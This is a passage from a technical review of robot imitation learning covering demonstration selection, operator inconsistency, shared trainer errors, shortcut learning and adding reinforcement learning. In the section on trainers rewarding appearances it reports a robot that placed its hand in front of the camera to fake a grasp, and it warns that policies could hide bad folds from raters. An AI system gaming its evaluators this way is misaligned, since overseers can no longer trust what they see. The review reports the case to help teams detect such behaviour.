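A policy's own attempts provide more direct evidence about which demonstrations help. *CUPID* (2025) trains a policy on all the demonstrations, runs it, and estimates how much each demonstration contributed to its successes and failures. Demo-SCORE, from *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (2025), also uses the policy's attempts. Its main simulated experiments used 100 from each of four stages of training. Collecting attempts takes robot time, so it is much easier in simulation than on real hardware. A related thesis, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), argues for such methods because intuitive quality scores sometimes work worse than choosing demonstrations at random.

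Xu and colleagues compared several methods of selecting demonstrations from the robomimic data, using a random subset of the same size as a control. The table shows a diffusion policy's success rates on the Square task. The policy trained on all 300 demonstrations succeeded 79.7% of the time.

| Demonstrations kept (%) | Random | Shortest | CUPID | Most varied paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 62.5 | 63.0 | 62.8 | 41.7 |
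| 50 | 70.7 | 76.5 | 77.2 | 68.5 |
| 75 | 76.3 | 80.4 | 82.0 | 77.0 |

Keeping the shortest half of the demonstrations was clearly better than keeping a random half, but no better than keeping them all. Xu and colleagues found no selection method that significantly beat the full dataset on either Square or Can. An improvement is still possible, since the 95% interval for CUPID at 75% runs from a loss of 1.5 percentage points to a gain of 6.1. Their version of CUPID took 36 hours on a graphics processor to score the demonstrations, and the rankings from three separately trained policies agreed only weakly.

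This result may not contradict DemInf's improvement on the same tasks, because Xu and colleagues didn't test DemInf and they used diffusion policies. Hejna and colleagues used simpler policies on camera images for these tasks. Diffusion policies can represent several possible actions, so conflicting demonstrations probably harm them less and filtering has less to correct.

The way researchers score policies can also make selecting demonstrations appear to help. Xu and colleagues first tested each policy at several stages of training, with 50 attempts per stage, and reported its best result. By this measure, keeping the shortest 75% of demonstrations seemed to raise success from 76.7% to 86.7%. When they tested only the policy from the final stage, with 200 attempts and new test conditions, success was 80.5% with all the demonstrations and 79.5% with the selected ones. At a true success rate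 of 80%, a score from 50 attempts has a standard error of nearly 6 percentage points, so the best of several such scores is partly due to luck.

For a team with a few hundred demonstrations and a modern policy, it makes sense to train on all the data first. Filtering is more promising when the data contains obvious faults or the policy can output only one action.

### Telling the policy who is demonstrating

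A team can keep all its demonstrations by labeling each one with its operator and training a policy π(a | o, c), where c is the label. When the robot works alone, the team sets c to the operator whose style it wants the robot to follow. Conditioning on c accounts for the variation between operators, while the shared network can still learn from all of them how objects look and move.

The label can also describe quality, for instance 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The team then always requests a 1. If nobody recorded which operator produced which data, software can try to estimate each operator's expertise during training.

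Operator labels don't help with a trainer who alternates between left and right, and an operator with only ten demonstrations may give the policy too little data to learn a separate style. Guo and colleagues trained without operator labels, so their experiment didn't measure how much of the 13% excess the labels would recover. Teams should still record each operator's name, since doing so takes almost no effort.

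### Helping operators while they record

Preventing inconsistency should waste less recording time than filtering it out later, because an operator can repeat the same fault for a whole day. Narayanan, Shahapurkar and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation*, built a system at Siemens that gives operators feedback soon after each demonstration ends. A vision-language model estimates from the camera images which part of the task the robot is doing. Other software measures jerky movement, pauses, repeated opening and closing of the gripper, and movement close to the robot's limits. The system then uses a language model to explain to the operator what went wrong, when it happened and what to change.

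The researchers tested the system on 100 demonstrations with a humanoid robot, and 28 of the demonstrations were failures. The system caught 24 of the failures and wrongly flagged 2 successes. Its analysis took 43 seconds after each demonstration, or about 20 if it began during the recording. A human expert needed 15 seconds, so the system saves an expert's attention but doesn't make feedback faster.

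In a pilot study, three beginners each made 30 attempts at passing an object from one robot hand to the other and dropping it in a bin. The one who received feedback on this task succeeded 87% of the time, and the other two 67% and 53%. With so few people, the difference could easily come from talent. A successful attempt also had to have no more than three errors, and the system that gave the feedback appears to have counted the same errors. The operator may have learned to avoid those errors without producing better data, and the researchers didn't test this by training a policy on the recordings.

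Better controls can reduce inconsistency without any coaching. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026) traces missing information, inconsistent calibration and redundant motion in training data back to the choice of robot and controls. In *Smooth Operator*, a new method of converting human finger positions into robot ones reduced jitter and raised operators' success rate to 54.1%, from 44.0% with a widely used method, although successful attempts took longer. Touch feedback can matter even more. In *HapticWorld* (2026), a policy wiped a whiteboard in 19 of 20 attempts when its operators had felt the forces in a simulator, and in 5 of 20 when they hadn't.

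Software can also take over part of the movement. In *Adaptor*, the operator gives rough guidance and a vision-language-action model works out the precise actions. This made results more similar across operators with different levels of experience. But a policy trained on these recordings partly copies the assisting model, including its mistakes.

### Which differences to keep

Making all demonstrations alike would remove useful variety as well as conflict. The two terms of mutual information help distinguish the two. H(A | S) rises when trainers act differently in the same situation for no reason, which makes the policy harder to learn. But if trainers encounter different situations and respond sensibly to each, the data covers more states without becoming contradictory.

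Recoveries are of the second kind, since there is often only one sensible thing to do after dropping the nut. But a recovery also makes the demonstration longer and less smooth, which lowers many quality scores. Selecting the shortest quarter of the Square demonstrations left 60 from skilled operators and only 3 from unskilled ones, who had to regrasp the nut far more often. Narayanan and colleagues' system treats repeated backtracking between steps as an anomaly, so it could also discourage operators from showing recoveries. A team can mark recoveries during recording and exempt them from such filters. If the recording also includes the mistake, the team can cut that part so that the policy learns only the recovery.

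Different styles are worth keeping when the situation determines which one works. Gripping a mug by the handle and gripping it by the rim are both useful if the handle sometimes faces away from the robot. If either grip would do, the operators should agree on one. Variety in the shape of the movements is not valuable in itself. When Xu and colleagues kept the quarter of the data with the most varied paths, the results were much worse than with a random quarter. On the Square task, 51 of the 75 demonstrations selected this way came from unskilled operators.

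Before recording starts, a team should settle arbitrary choices, such as which side to pass, where to grip and roughly how fast to move. It should deliberately vary the objects, places and starting positions, as Lin and colleagues did when they recorded in 32 places. When the budget is small and there is only one task, Guo and colleagues' results also support using one skilled operator to record all the demonstrations, provided that person can still visit enough places.

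## Finding errors that trainers share

A clumsy demonstration does limited harm if other trainers are clumsy in different ways, because their mistakes partly cancel out. Mistakes that all the trainers make in the same direction don't cancel. Suppose the angle of a screen makes operators put a cup down 1 cm too far to the left on average, and their attempts scatter by about 3 cm around that point. The average of n demonstrations then has an expected squared error of

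b² + σ²/n

where b is the shared error and σ is the scatter. With 9 demonstrations this is 1 + 1 = 2 cm², and with 900 it is 1.01 cm². Thousands more from the same operators would still leave the cup 1 cm off.

Testing the policy's predictions on held-out demonstrations doesn't reveal an error that the trainers share, because those demonstrations contain it too. To find it, a team has to change something that stayed the same in all its recordings, such as the operator's view, the camera position, the instruction or the people.

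### When the trainer sees more than the robot

An operator in the same room as the robot can look around an obstacle that blocks the robot's camera. The recording then contains a sensible action but not the view it was based on.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A learner that copies the expert without this knowledge can only choose at random, so it finds the prize half the time. But in its training data, opening a box always led to the prize, so once the learner has opened box 1, its model predicts the prize with a probability of 1. The right answer is still 1/2, because the learner's choice was random and so, unlike the expert's, is not evidence of where the prize is.

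The mistake does more damage when a policy with memory makes several decisions in a row. In another example from the same paper, the best of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert picks the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. If the learner tries machine 3 and loses, the odds that machine 3 is the best should fall to a third of what they were. But the learner also treats its own choice as the expert's, which multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.1 = 6. Together, the two updates double the odds, so losing on a machine makes the learner more likely to choose it again.

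In three simulated runs of 20 rounds, this learner settled on the best machine once and on a wrong one twice. When the researchers made it learn only from wins and losses, it was mostly choosing the best machine by the end of all three runs.

Ortega and colleagues point out that this bias remains no matter how much data the learner has. Their remedy resembles DAgger. If the learner tries machine 3 and the expert still recommends machine 1, the learner can discover that its own choices aren't evidence. The bias also shrinks when the observations reveal what the expert knew.

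*Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* shows the effect on a real robot. The robot had to pick up a block with the nearer of its two hands, but the block started outside its cameras' view. The researchers trained π0.5 on three kinds of demonstration and ran each policy 30 times.

| How the operator demonstrated | Correct arm (%) | Task completed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Looking at the scene directly | 50 | 33 |
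| Using the robot's view, but already knowing where the block was | 53 | 40 |
| Using the robot's view and leaning the robot over to look first | 100 | 60 |

Restricting the operator's view wasn't enough, because the operator already knew where the block was. A good test is to limit operators to the recorded images and have someone else place the objects without telling them where. If an operator then hesitates, the recording probably lacks information the decision depends on.

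Matsumoto, Kinjo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Coordinated Visuomotor Box-Pushing from Solo Demonstrations*, found a similar benefit with small wheeled robots that push boxes into a hole. One operator drove a single robot to record the training data. All the policies did substantially better when the operator saw only that robot's camera images instead of the whole workspace, even though the narrower view can make the driving less efficient. Tripling the data recorded with the wider view brought only limited gains for a policy trained among moving robots, but it did help a policy trained among stationary ones when 20 robots shared the space.

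Operators can safely use information that the policy doesn't receive if the policy could infer it before it has to act. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), operators had side views for some tasks and knew the weight of each object in a sorting task. The policy received neither, but it did receive a record of the commanded and actual movements, and a heavy object should make an arm lag behind its commands.

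How the robot itself appears to operators may also matter. In *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns*, Yamaguchi, Kamiguchi and colleagues (2026) tested this with PointHand, an interface for controlling a simulated five-fingered hand. One version shows the hand's real shape. Another replaces it with 11 highlighted points at the fingertips and joints, so that operators can see past the hand. A third shows the same points but highlights only the five on the thumb and index finger.

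Eighteen novices (six for each version) and four experts, who saw the real shape, made 2,200 attempts to put a mug in a box. The researchers then trained policies on sets of 100 successful demonstrations from each group. One type of policy observed the robot's joint and wrist positions and a point cloud from a depth camera, in which the real hand could hide part of the mug. The other observed the 11 points on the hand and two on the mug. The table shows how often each group and policy succeeded. The policies had a limit of 400 steps (20 seconds).

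| What the operators saw | Operators (%) | Depth-camera policy (%) | Hand-point policy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real hand | 53.3 | 47.7 | 56.3 |
| All points highlighted | 58.7 | 54.0 | 53.7 |
| Thumb and index finger highlighted | 73.5 | 46.3 | 57.3 |
| Real hand (experts) | 90.0 | 62.0 | 70.0 |

Highlighting the thumb and index finger made novices much more successful. Yet their demonstrations produced the strongest novice-trained policy only when the policy observed hand points, and the weakest with the other form of observation. The lead with hand points was only 1 percentage point when the policies had 400 steps, but 14 points when they had 200. Yamaguchi and colleagues' explanation is that operators rely on what they see, so demonstrations that look consistent to them can be inconsistent given the different information a policy receives.

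The results only partly support this. Operators with all the points highlighted also saw the points that the second policy received, yet switching to that policy did not improve the results from their demonstrations. The two policies also had different network designs, and six novices per group is a small sample. In a trial on a physical robot, the depth-camera policies succeeded in 5 to 7 of 10 attempts, which is too close to rank them. The experiment is a good reason to test the operator's display and the policy's observations together, but not to adopt any particular display.

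### When the policy copies the wrong cue

A policy can have all the information the trainer used and still learn to rely on the wrong part of it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network trained on images that include the dashboard can predict braking very accurately from the light, so it learns to brake only when the light is on. When the network drives, the light stays off until the car brakes, so the car may never start braking. Recording more drivers wouldn't help, because the light works the same way for all of them.

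The researchers reproduced this problem in several simulated tasks by adding the previous action to the observation. In Pong, the policy with this extra information predicted held-out demonstrations better but played worse. They also cite a driving experiment in a realistic video game, where a network that received the car's past path predicted the expert's actions better than one that didn't, but had nearly twice as many collisions.

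Setting such a cue artificially exposes it. If someone switches the dashboard light on while the road is clear, a human driver keeps going, but a policy that relies on the light brakes. Testing every combination would be slow, since 10 possible cues give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sets of possible causes. De Haan and colleagues therefore trained one network that could ignore any chosen set of cues. To find the right set, they either asked the expert about situations where versions of the network disagreed most, or let the versions act and compared their rewards. The first approach needed far fewer questions than DAgger.

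In robot data, the camera angle or the background can play the part of the brake light. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, note that large robot datasets combine many smaller collections, each with its own few tasks and camera positions. The view alone may then be enough to identify the task. They measure this with mutual information, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For two equally large collections that have no tasks or camera positions in common, it is

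2I(u; v) / (H(u) + H(v)) = 4 / (C + 4)

where u is the task, v is the camera position and C is the total variety of tasks and positions within the two collections, in bits. If each collection has one task and one position, C is 0 and the result is 1, so the position fully determines the task. If each has four equally common tasks and four equally common positions, C is 8 and the result falls to 1/3. But the position still reveals which collection a recording came from, so I(u; v) itself stays at 1 bit. To remove this clue, the collections have to overlap.

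Xing and colleagues tested this on a real robot arm with π0, the predecessor of π0.5. They recorded demonstrations of one object from one camera position and a second object from another. When they swapped the positions, the policy succeeded only 20% of the time and often did the task it had seen from that camera position, whatever the instruction. Adding demonstrations of a third object from both positions eliminated this error and raised success with the original objects to 75%, even though the training data still didn't show them from the swapped positions. Using software to generate the missing views instead raised success to 55%.

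Adding variety can make the problem worse if each task is recorded under its own conditions. In a simulation, the researchers increased the number of camera positions from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own position. A small vision-language-action model then failed every time a task came with an unfamiliar position. Lin and colleagues could safely record a different object in each place because the robot did the same task everywhere, so the place didn't reveal what to do. When the data covers several tasks, a team should record each task in several places and several tasks in each place.

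A team can also test for these shortcuts by changing the instruction. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) did this with simulated tasks from the Libero benchmark. The policy π0.5 succeeded 96.9% of the time with the usual instructions and 51.7% of the time with none. Without instructions, it succeeded only 10.2% of the time on the group of tasks that all take place in the same scene, which suggests that elsewhere it could identify the task from the scene. When the researchers requested a different task in a familiar scene, the policy completed the new task 13.2% of the time and the old one 60.9%.

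*LangForce* (2026) reports a similar result. A model trained without instructions succeeded on 44.6% of attempts across 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8% for one trained with them. A high score on familiar scenes is therefore weak evidence that a robot follows instructions.

An object's location can also become a shortcut. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) kept the instruction the same but swapped the positions of the requested object and another one. The policy π0.5 reached the requested object in only 42 of 200 attempts and usually went to its old place. The network did connect the object's name with the right part of the image, but a more direct route from the instruction to the action usually overrode this connection. By a stricter count, blocking the direct route raised correct reaches from 29 to 64. With that route blocked, the policy still reached the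 object in 199 of 200 attempts in the original scenes, so ordinary tests would not have revealed the conflict.

The researchers then strengthened the route through the image and weakened the direct one while the policy was running. This raised task success with moved objects from 16.6% to 40.8% without any new data, still far below the 98% that Fang and colleagues measured with objects in their usual places.

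### When the trainer rewards appearances

When people train a robot by judging its behavior, it learns to do whatever they approve of, which may only look like success. In an example from OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding it.

More evaluators wouldn't have solved this, since they would all have watched the same misleading clips. More practice can make such errors worse, because reinforcement learning searches for whatever scores well. A robot practising alone can exploit a badly written reward in the same way, but here the problem was what the evaluators could see.

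OpenAI fixed this problem by adding thick white lines to the images, which helped people judge depth. A second camera at the side would also have exposed the false grasp. The same risk exists with laundry. Someone who labels photographs of a finished stack can't see a crumpled sleeve in the middle, so continued practice could favour policies that leave bad folds out of sight.

To check for this, a team can inspect by hand the shirts from a random sample of attempts labelled as successes. If 60 in a row are properly folded, the share of false successes is probably below 5%, because at 5% the chance of finding none would be only 0.95⁶⁰ = 4.6%. The team should repeat the check after each round of practice, since the new policy may fail in new ways that still get labelled as successes.

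A reward model can also learn the wrong goal when the trainer's judgement isn't at fault. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) describes reward models that were trained on 52,326 comparisons and could observe every feature the comparisons depended on. The models predicted new comparisons well, but policies trained on the learned rewards performed very poorly by the true reward. The learned rewards still scored these policies above policies trained on the true reward. In one task, a robot arm was supposed to scratch an itch but instead turned its last section in circles near the right spot.

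As with the brake light, some arm movements went along with good scratching without causing it. Accuracy on held-out comparisons didn't reveal the error, so a team also needs to train a policy on the reward and check how the policy behaves.

### What trainers expect of the robot

Trainers adjust their teaching to what they think the robot already knows. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviews 20 studies of people teaching robots. In some of these, the robot followed a script and learned nothing, yet its gaze and responses led people to exaggerate their movements or change their timing. People also simplified their demonstrations when the robot seemed to succeed. If a robot looks at a mug's handle before the trainer reaches for it, the trainer may assume the robot knows where to grip and skip the careful approach. Trainers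 who see the same gaze may all leave out this step.

Such expectations can also be useful. In one of the studies, the robot either moved to a new position between demonstrations or stayed put. It didn't learn anything until the end in either case, but people who saw it move placed more importance on varied demonstrations. Their data was more varied and led to better performance, although some of the variety may have come from the robot's new positions.

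Dallas and colleagues chose these studies to try out a new way of classifying human-robot teaching, so their review doesn't show how common or large such effects are. Researchers could test for the effects directly by having half the trainers teach a robot whose gaze follows the object and the other half teach one that looks straight ahead, then training a policy on each set of demonstrations. A simpler precaution is to show trainers the current policy's unaided attempts before they record, so that their expectations reflect what it can do.

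Trainers share other habits, such as giving more praise than blame, and their equipment can add further shared errors. In *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality*, the researchers replaced up to 80% of the demonstrations for a block-moving task with ones that included pauses and detours like those that awkward controls cause. The resulting policies kept about 90% of the extra distance but only 45% of the extra jerkiness. A policy may therefore smooth out an operator's shaky movements but still copy a detour that the controls force on everyone, just as it can copy operators' slowness. Having the same people repeat the task with different controls would show which detours come from the equipment.

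### Whose homes and bodies are recorded

The people who record demonstrations also determine which homes, tools and ways of moving the robot learns from. Yang reports that the data company Micro1 has about 4,000 people filming household tasks in 71 countries. Its competitor Objectways has mostly American customers, some of whom pay extra for footage from US homes because they expect Americans to buy household robots first. US workers can earn three times as much as those in Vietnam or India. Objectways' founder, Ravi Rajalingam, points out that kitchens and even brooms differ greatly between India and the United States.

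The bodies of the people recording could also matter. A camera on a tall person's head shows a kitchen counter from above, while one on a wheelchair user's head shows it from closer to counter height. If nearly everyone in the data stands and reaches with the right hand, the policy will have few examples of other ways to do the task.

There is little evidence that these imbalances affect how robots behave. Yang describes what companies buy, not how well the resulting robots work in different homes. Lin and colleagues found that new places were harder for a policy than new objects, and Xing and colleagues showed that policies can tie their actions to irrelevant parts of the image. Both results make it plausible that a robot trained mostly in American kitchens would fail more often in Indian ones, but neither experiment compared countries, incomes or bodies. They are even weaker evidence that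 a robot would treat some people worse than others, because the tasks involved handling objects, not serving people.

A team could test for unequal performance by running the same policy in homes from each group. It would need about 290 attempts per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 80% and 70% at the usual 5% significance level. Even a clear difference might only mean that one group's test kitchens were harder to work in. To tell whether the training data was the cause, the team would have to train a second policy on the same total amount of data, with more of it from the group where the first policy did worse, and see whether the gap narrows.

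## Deciding when to add reward or self-supervision

A robot with careful, consistent trainers can still run out of things to learn from them. Amin and colleagues explain that as the shirt-folding robot's policy approached the speed of the expert operators, corrections became hard to provide, so further improvement had to come from the robot's own practice. Researchers disagree about whether a team should turn to practice only at that point or much earlier, and about how much a robot could learn just by predicting what its sensors will record.

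### The case for learning from experience

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, and David Silver, who led the development of the Go program AlphaGo, think agents must learn mostly from their own experience. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that a strong agent eventually has little left to learn from a fixed collection of human data, while the experience it generates improves as it gets stronger. One of their examples is AlphaProof, a theorem-proving program that started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated 100 million more by itself.

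Silver and Sutton also argue that human judgement limits how well an agent can perform. If a trainer rates actions without waiting for the consequences, the agent can't discover strategies that the trainer underrates. Suppose a robot snaps a crumpled shirt to flatten it. A trainer who has never seen anyone fold that way might press the blame button at once, and the robot would abandon a trick that could save 20 seconds. Silver and Sutton want "grounded" rewards, which measure what an action did to the world.

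Grounded rewards can still come from people. In one of their examples, someone who has eaten a cake says whether it was tasty, unlike an expert who judges the recipe in advance. The success labels for the shirt robot are also grounded, because the rater judges a shirt that the robot has already folded. Praise and blame given during the movement usually aren't grounded. A team can accept this argument and still use human judges, as long as the judges rate results.

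Sutton also argued, in *Richard Sutton*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, that imitation data records what a person did in a situation but doesn't define what would make an action right. An agent with a reward can test any advice, including human advice, by checking whether it leads to more reward. Sutton also thinks the world is too big for anyone to teach an agent everything in advance. A household robot, for example, may find a drawer that sticks in a way no recording shows. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton and his co-founder at the company Oak Lab make the same argument about simulators, which they consider far simpler than the world, and call synthetic data "a big mistake".

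The best evidence for this position comes from board games. AlphaGo learned partly from human games, while its successor AlphaZero learned only by playing against itself and became the stronger player. But a computer can check who won at Go and start another game almost instantly. If a robot needed 100 million attempts to learn to fold a shirt, at 200 seconds each, it would take 634 years of continuous folding, or nearly eight months for 1,000 robots. Sutton responds that robots, unlike children, can copy what one of them has learned.

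Defining the reward is a separate problem. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier agents didn't move from simulated problems with one exact reward to open-ended reality, where rewards seem ill-defined. As a possible solution, they sketch a network that combines many measurements into a reward according to the user's goal and adjusts when the user is dissatisfied. Silver now leads Ineffable Intelligence, a company worth $5 billion according to Kahn's *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (2026). The company aims to build superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing programs.

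### Imitation as a head start

Patel's reply to Sutton, *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, argues that imitation and reinforcement learning complement each other. Imitation can supply the first successes, without which practice teaches almost nothing. Suppose random movements would fold a shirt once in a million attempts. A robot that made 300 attempts would have a 0.03% chance of succeeding at least once. In the same number of attempts, a policy that had learned from demonstrations and succeeded half the time would produce about 150 successes and 150 failures to compare.

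Patel points out that AlphaGo played better than any human even though it had started with human games. Patel thinks human data stops helping much at a large enough scale but needn't do harm, and compares it to fossil fuels, without which society couldn't have got from water wheels to solar panels. Silver uses the same comparison to argue the opposite. In Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás de nova aposta bilionária*, he describes human data as a fossil fuel that provided an amazing shortcut, and systems that learn for themselves as a renewable source.

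Sutton and Patel agree that human data is a shortcut but disagree about whether taking it causes trouble later. Sutton told Patel that starting from human knowledge needn't be bad in principle, but that in practice researchers have always become attached to it and lost out to methods that scale better.

That claim is mainly about researchers, but robots can have a similar problem. A policy that starts from demonstrations mostly tries variations on them, so it might perfect a human way of folding a shirt without ever trying to snap it through the air. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that their robot explores in a fairly simple way, relying on randomness in its policy and on human interventions to find new solutions.

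Other developers expect robots to learn mostly from demonstrations. Their best evidence is that Generalist's models needed less new data per task as the company increased their pretraining. If this continues, a team could add a task with a few recordings, without defining a reward or letting robots fail hundreds of times. People can also demonstrate tasks that are hard to score, such as arranging flowers, and the robot's movements stay close to ones a person chose.

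Imitation is weakest at achieving the last few per cent of reliability. A robot that folds 100 shirts a day with 99% success spoils one a day on average, and another thousand recordings of good folds may contain little information about that failure. Physical Intelligence already had tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations when it let its robots practise, so its results are a good test of how much practice can add to imitation.

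### How the shirt-folding robot learns from practice

After each attempt, human raters judge several aspects of quality, and the researchers combine these judgements into a success label. The robot loses a point of reward for every step and receives a large penalty if the label marks the attempt as a failure.

To estimate which steps mattered, the researchers train a second network, the value function, to predict the remaining reward from the current observation and instruction. If an attempt succeeded 5,000 steps after an image, the training target for that image is −5,000. Every image from a failed attempt gets a very low target. The network learns from thousands of examples how promising each situation is, so its prediction should drop when the robot makes a mistake.

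The software can then calculate the advantage of what the robot did at a given moment:

A = (sum of the next 50 rewards) + V(o₅₀) − V(o₀)

Here o₀ is the observation at that moment, o₅₀ is the one 50 steps (one second) later, and V is the predicted future reward. Suppose the network first predicts that the robot needs another 5,000 steps. If it predicts 4,900 a second later, the advantage is −50 − 4,900 + 5,000 = +50, because the robot made 100 steps' worth of progress in 50 steps. If a sleeve slips and the prediction rises to 5,300, the advantage is −350. MacGlashan and colleagues treated a trainer's praise as an estimate of the advantage, while here a network estimates it from the results of whole attempts.

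The policy receives the advantage as text rather than as a number. During training, the software adds the words "Advantage: positive" to the policy's input if the advantage is above a threshold and "Advantage: negative" if it isn't. The policy learns to imitate all the recorded actions, good and bad, with these words in its input. When the robot works alone, the software supplies "Advantage: positive", so the policy produces the kind of action that those words accompanied in training.

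Labeling parts of an attempt separately lets the policy learn from failed attempts. A robot may flatten a shirt well for 30 seconds and then ruin the fold, and the labels can distinguish the two stretches. The team can also adjust the threshold for a positive label. For most tasks, the researchers set it so that about 40% of the practice data counted as positive. For T-shirts and shorts, where the policy was already reliable but slow, they made the threshold stricter, so that about 10% counted.

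A small calculation shows how asking for positive actions changes behaviour. By Bayes' rule,

π(a | o, positive) ∝ π(a | o) × P(positive | o, a)

Suppose the current policy grasps a shirt by the sleeve 20% of the time and by the collar 80% of the time. If the sleeve grasp earns a positive label in 60% of cases and the collar grasp in 20%, the new policy uses the sleeve 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.16) = 43% of the time. If these rates stayed the same, another round would raise this to 69%. But a grasp that the policy never uses has a probability of 0, which stays 0 when multiplied by any label rate. In this idealized form, practice can only strengthen actions that the policy or an operator already produces sometimes.

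The software marks every action from an operator's takeover as positive, whatever the value function predicts, so even a slow or clumsy correction counts as good behaviour. This makes sense if experts always provide good corrections, as Amin and colleagues assume, but they also note that interrupting a robot is disruptive and that even experts can't guarantee consistent quality. They see corrections mainly as a way to fix large mistakes, while the robot's unaided practice refines details such as speed.

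| Task | Attempts per round | Rounds | Effect on successes per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | 300 unaided | 2 | 50% more |
| Varied laundry | 450 unaided, 287 corrected | Not stated | More than doubled |
| Espresso | 414 unaided, 429 corrected | 1 | More than doubled |
| Cardboard boxes | 600 unaided, 360 corrected | 2 | Doubled |

The failure rate also fell by about half on the hardest tasks, varied laundry and espresso. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight. Final success rates were above 90% on every task except varied laundry, which the researchers measured on button-up shirts, one of the most difficult items.

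Most of the gain on espresso must have come from the robot making coffee much faster. If the failure rate halved to below 10%, the earlier success rate was already about 80% or higher. Going from 80% to 90% yields only 12.5% more successes from the same number of attempts.

The researchers didn't compare practice with an equal number of extra demonstrations, so some of the improvement could come from having more data for each task. The T-shirt result is the clearest evidence that the reward helped, because the robot improved without any corrections. Two other reinforcement learning methods did far worse on the same task with the same data. One of them, which mostly ignored actions with a low advantage, reached a reasonable success rate but produced a slower policy.

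The espresso result is also evidence against the view that demonstrations alone are enough. If no attempt ran past the 200-second limit, all 843 took less than 47 hours, a tiny fraction of the time already spent on demonstrations. But people still had to provide every success label, and an operator was ready to take over in half of the attempts.

### From many demonstrations to none

In smaller systems, a few demonstrations may be enough to get practice started. Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations*, trained a simulated five-fingered hand to hammer in a nail. This took about six hours of simulated practice with 25 demonstrations, compared with about 50 hours without any.

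Real robots often get stuck during practice on problems that a person could fix in seconds. In HIL-SERL, a system that Luo, Xu and colleagues published in 2025, an operator watches the robot practise and steers it out of trouble. The policy learns from both the corrected movements and its own attempts. The operator's interventions speed up learning but require attention throughout.

*One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the operator with simple rules. If the robot strays more than 2 cm from the path of a single demonstration, software moves it back towards a point further along that path. If the robot gets stuck near the object, the software pulls it back to a safe point and replays part of the demonstration. Once the robot succeeds in an attempt with fewer than ten interventions, the software stops intervening.

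The last rule was important. When the researchers left the automatic help on while a robot learned to open a drawer, its performance peaked and then declined because the policy had come to rely on the help.

The table shows how many minutes of training each system needed before it succeeded 50 times out of 50. The last column gives the success rate of SERL, which both systems build on, after it had trained for as long as the one-demonstration system. HIL-SERL and SERL each started with 20 demonstrations.

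| Task | One demonstration, automatic help (minutes) | HIL-SERL (minutes) | SERL, no help (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a USB plug | 8 | 6 | 40 |
| Inserting a power plug | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Hanging up a hanger | 33 | 48 | 0 |
| Hanging up correction tape | 25 | 60 | 12 |
| Hanging up a spoon | 35 | 70 | 0 |
| Opening a drawer | 45 | 45 | 0 |

Over the six tasks, the one-demonstration system needed 154 minutes and HIL-SERL needed 237. SERL's results show that a reward and 20 demonstrations may not be enough if nothing helps the robot recover from mistakes. Behaviour cloning did poorly on the most precise tasks, succeeding in 5 of 50 trials with the USB plug and 2 of 50 with the power plug after 20 demonstrations of each.

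The title's claim that one demonstration is enough holds only under narrow conditions. The robot already held the object and started 10 to 20 cm from its target, and in the main experiments nothing changed position between attempts. A person also labelled the successes by hand and chose the recovery points on the path. Liu and colleagues varied the power plug's starting position by up to 3 cm, but kept the socket fixed. They acknowledge that one path isn't enough to recover from failures in tasks that can go wrong in many different ways. The method looks promising for a factory robot that repeatedly inserts the same connector, but much less so for household laundry.

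A legged robot can learn to walk without demonstrations. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues simulated thousands of copies of a four-legged robot on one graphics processor. They trained a policy for flat ground in under four minutes and one for uneven ground in about twenty, then ran the policies on a real robot. The simulator can compute the reward from how well the robot matches a commanded speed, and falls in simulation don't damage hardware. Walking would also be hard to demonstrate, because a person can't easily control a dozen leg joints by hand while keeping the robot balanced.

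This result is evidence against rejecting all synthetic data. A simulator can be useful without matching the whole world if the policy can tolerate the differences, and researchers train for this by varying the friction and pushing the simulated robots. Sutton's warning applies more strongly to a robot folding laundry, because layers of cloth stick, stretch and slide in ways that are hard to simulate accurately, and a small error can leave a sleeve in a completely different place.

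A team can use its policy's current success rate to decide when practice is worthwhile. At 2%, 300 attempts would produce only about six successes, so more demonstrations or corrections are probably a better use of robot time. At 50%, the same attempts would produce plenty of successes and failures to compare. Near 100%, practice can still improve speed, as it did with T-shirts. This assumes that someone can label results reliably and that failures are quick to clean up, as with a dropped shirt but not a dropped espresso cup.

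If practice works only with a narrow range of movements, a team can also use corrections to restrict the search, as Singh and colleagues did with their tray-stacking robot.

### Learning by prediction

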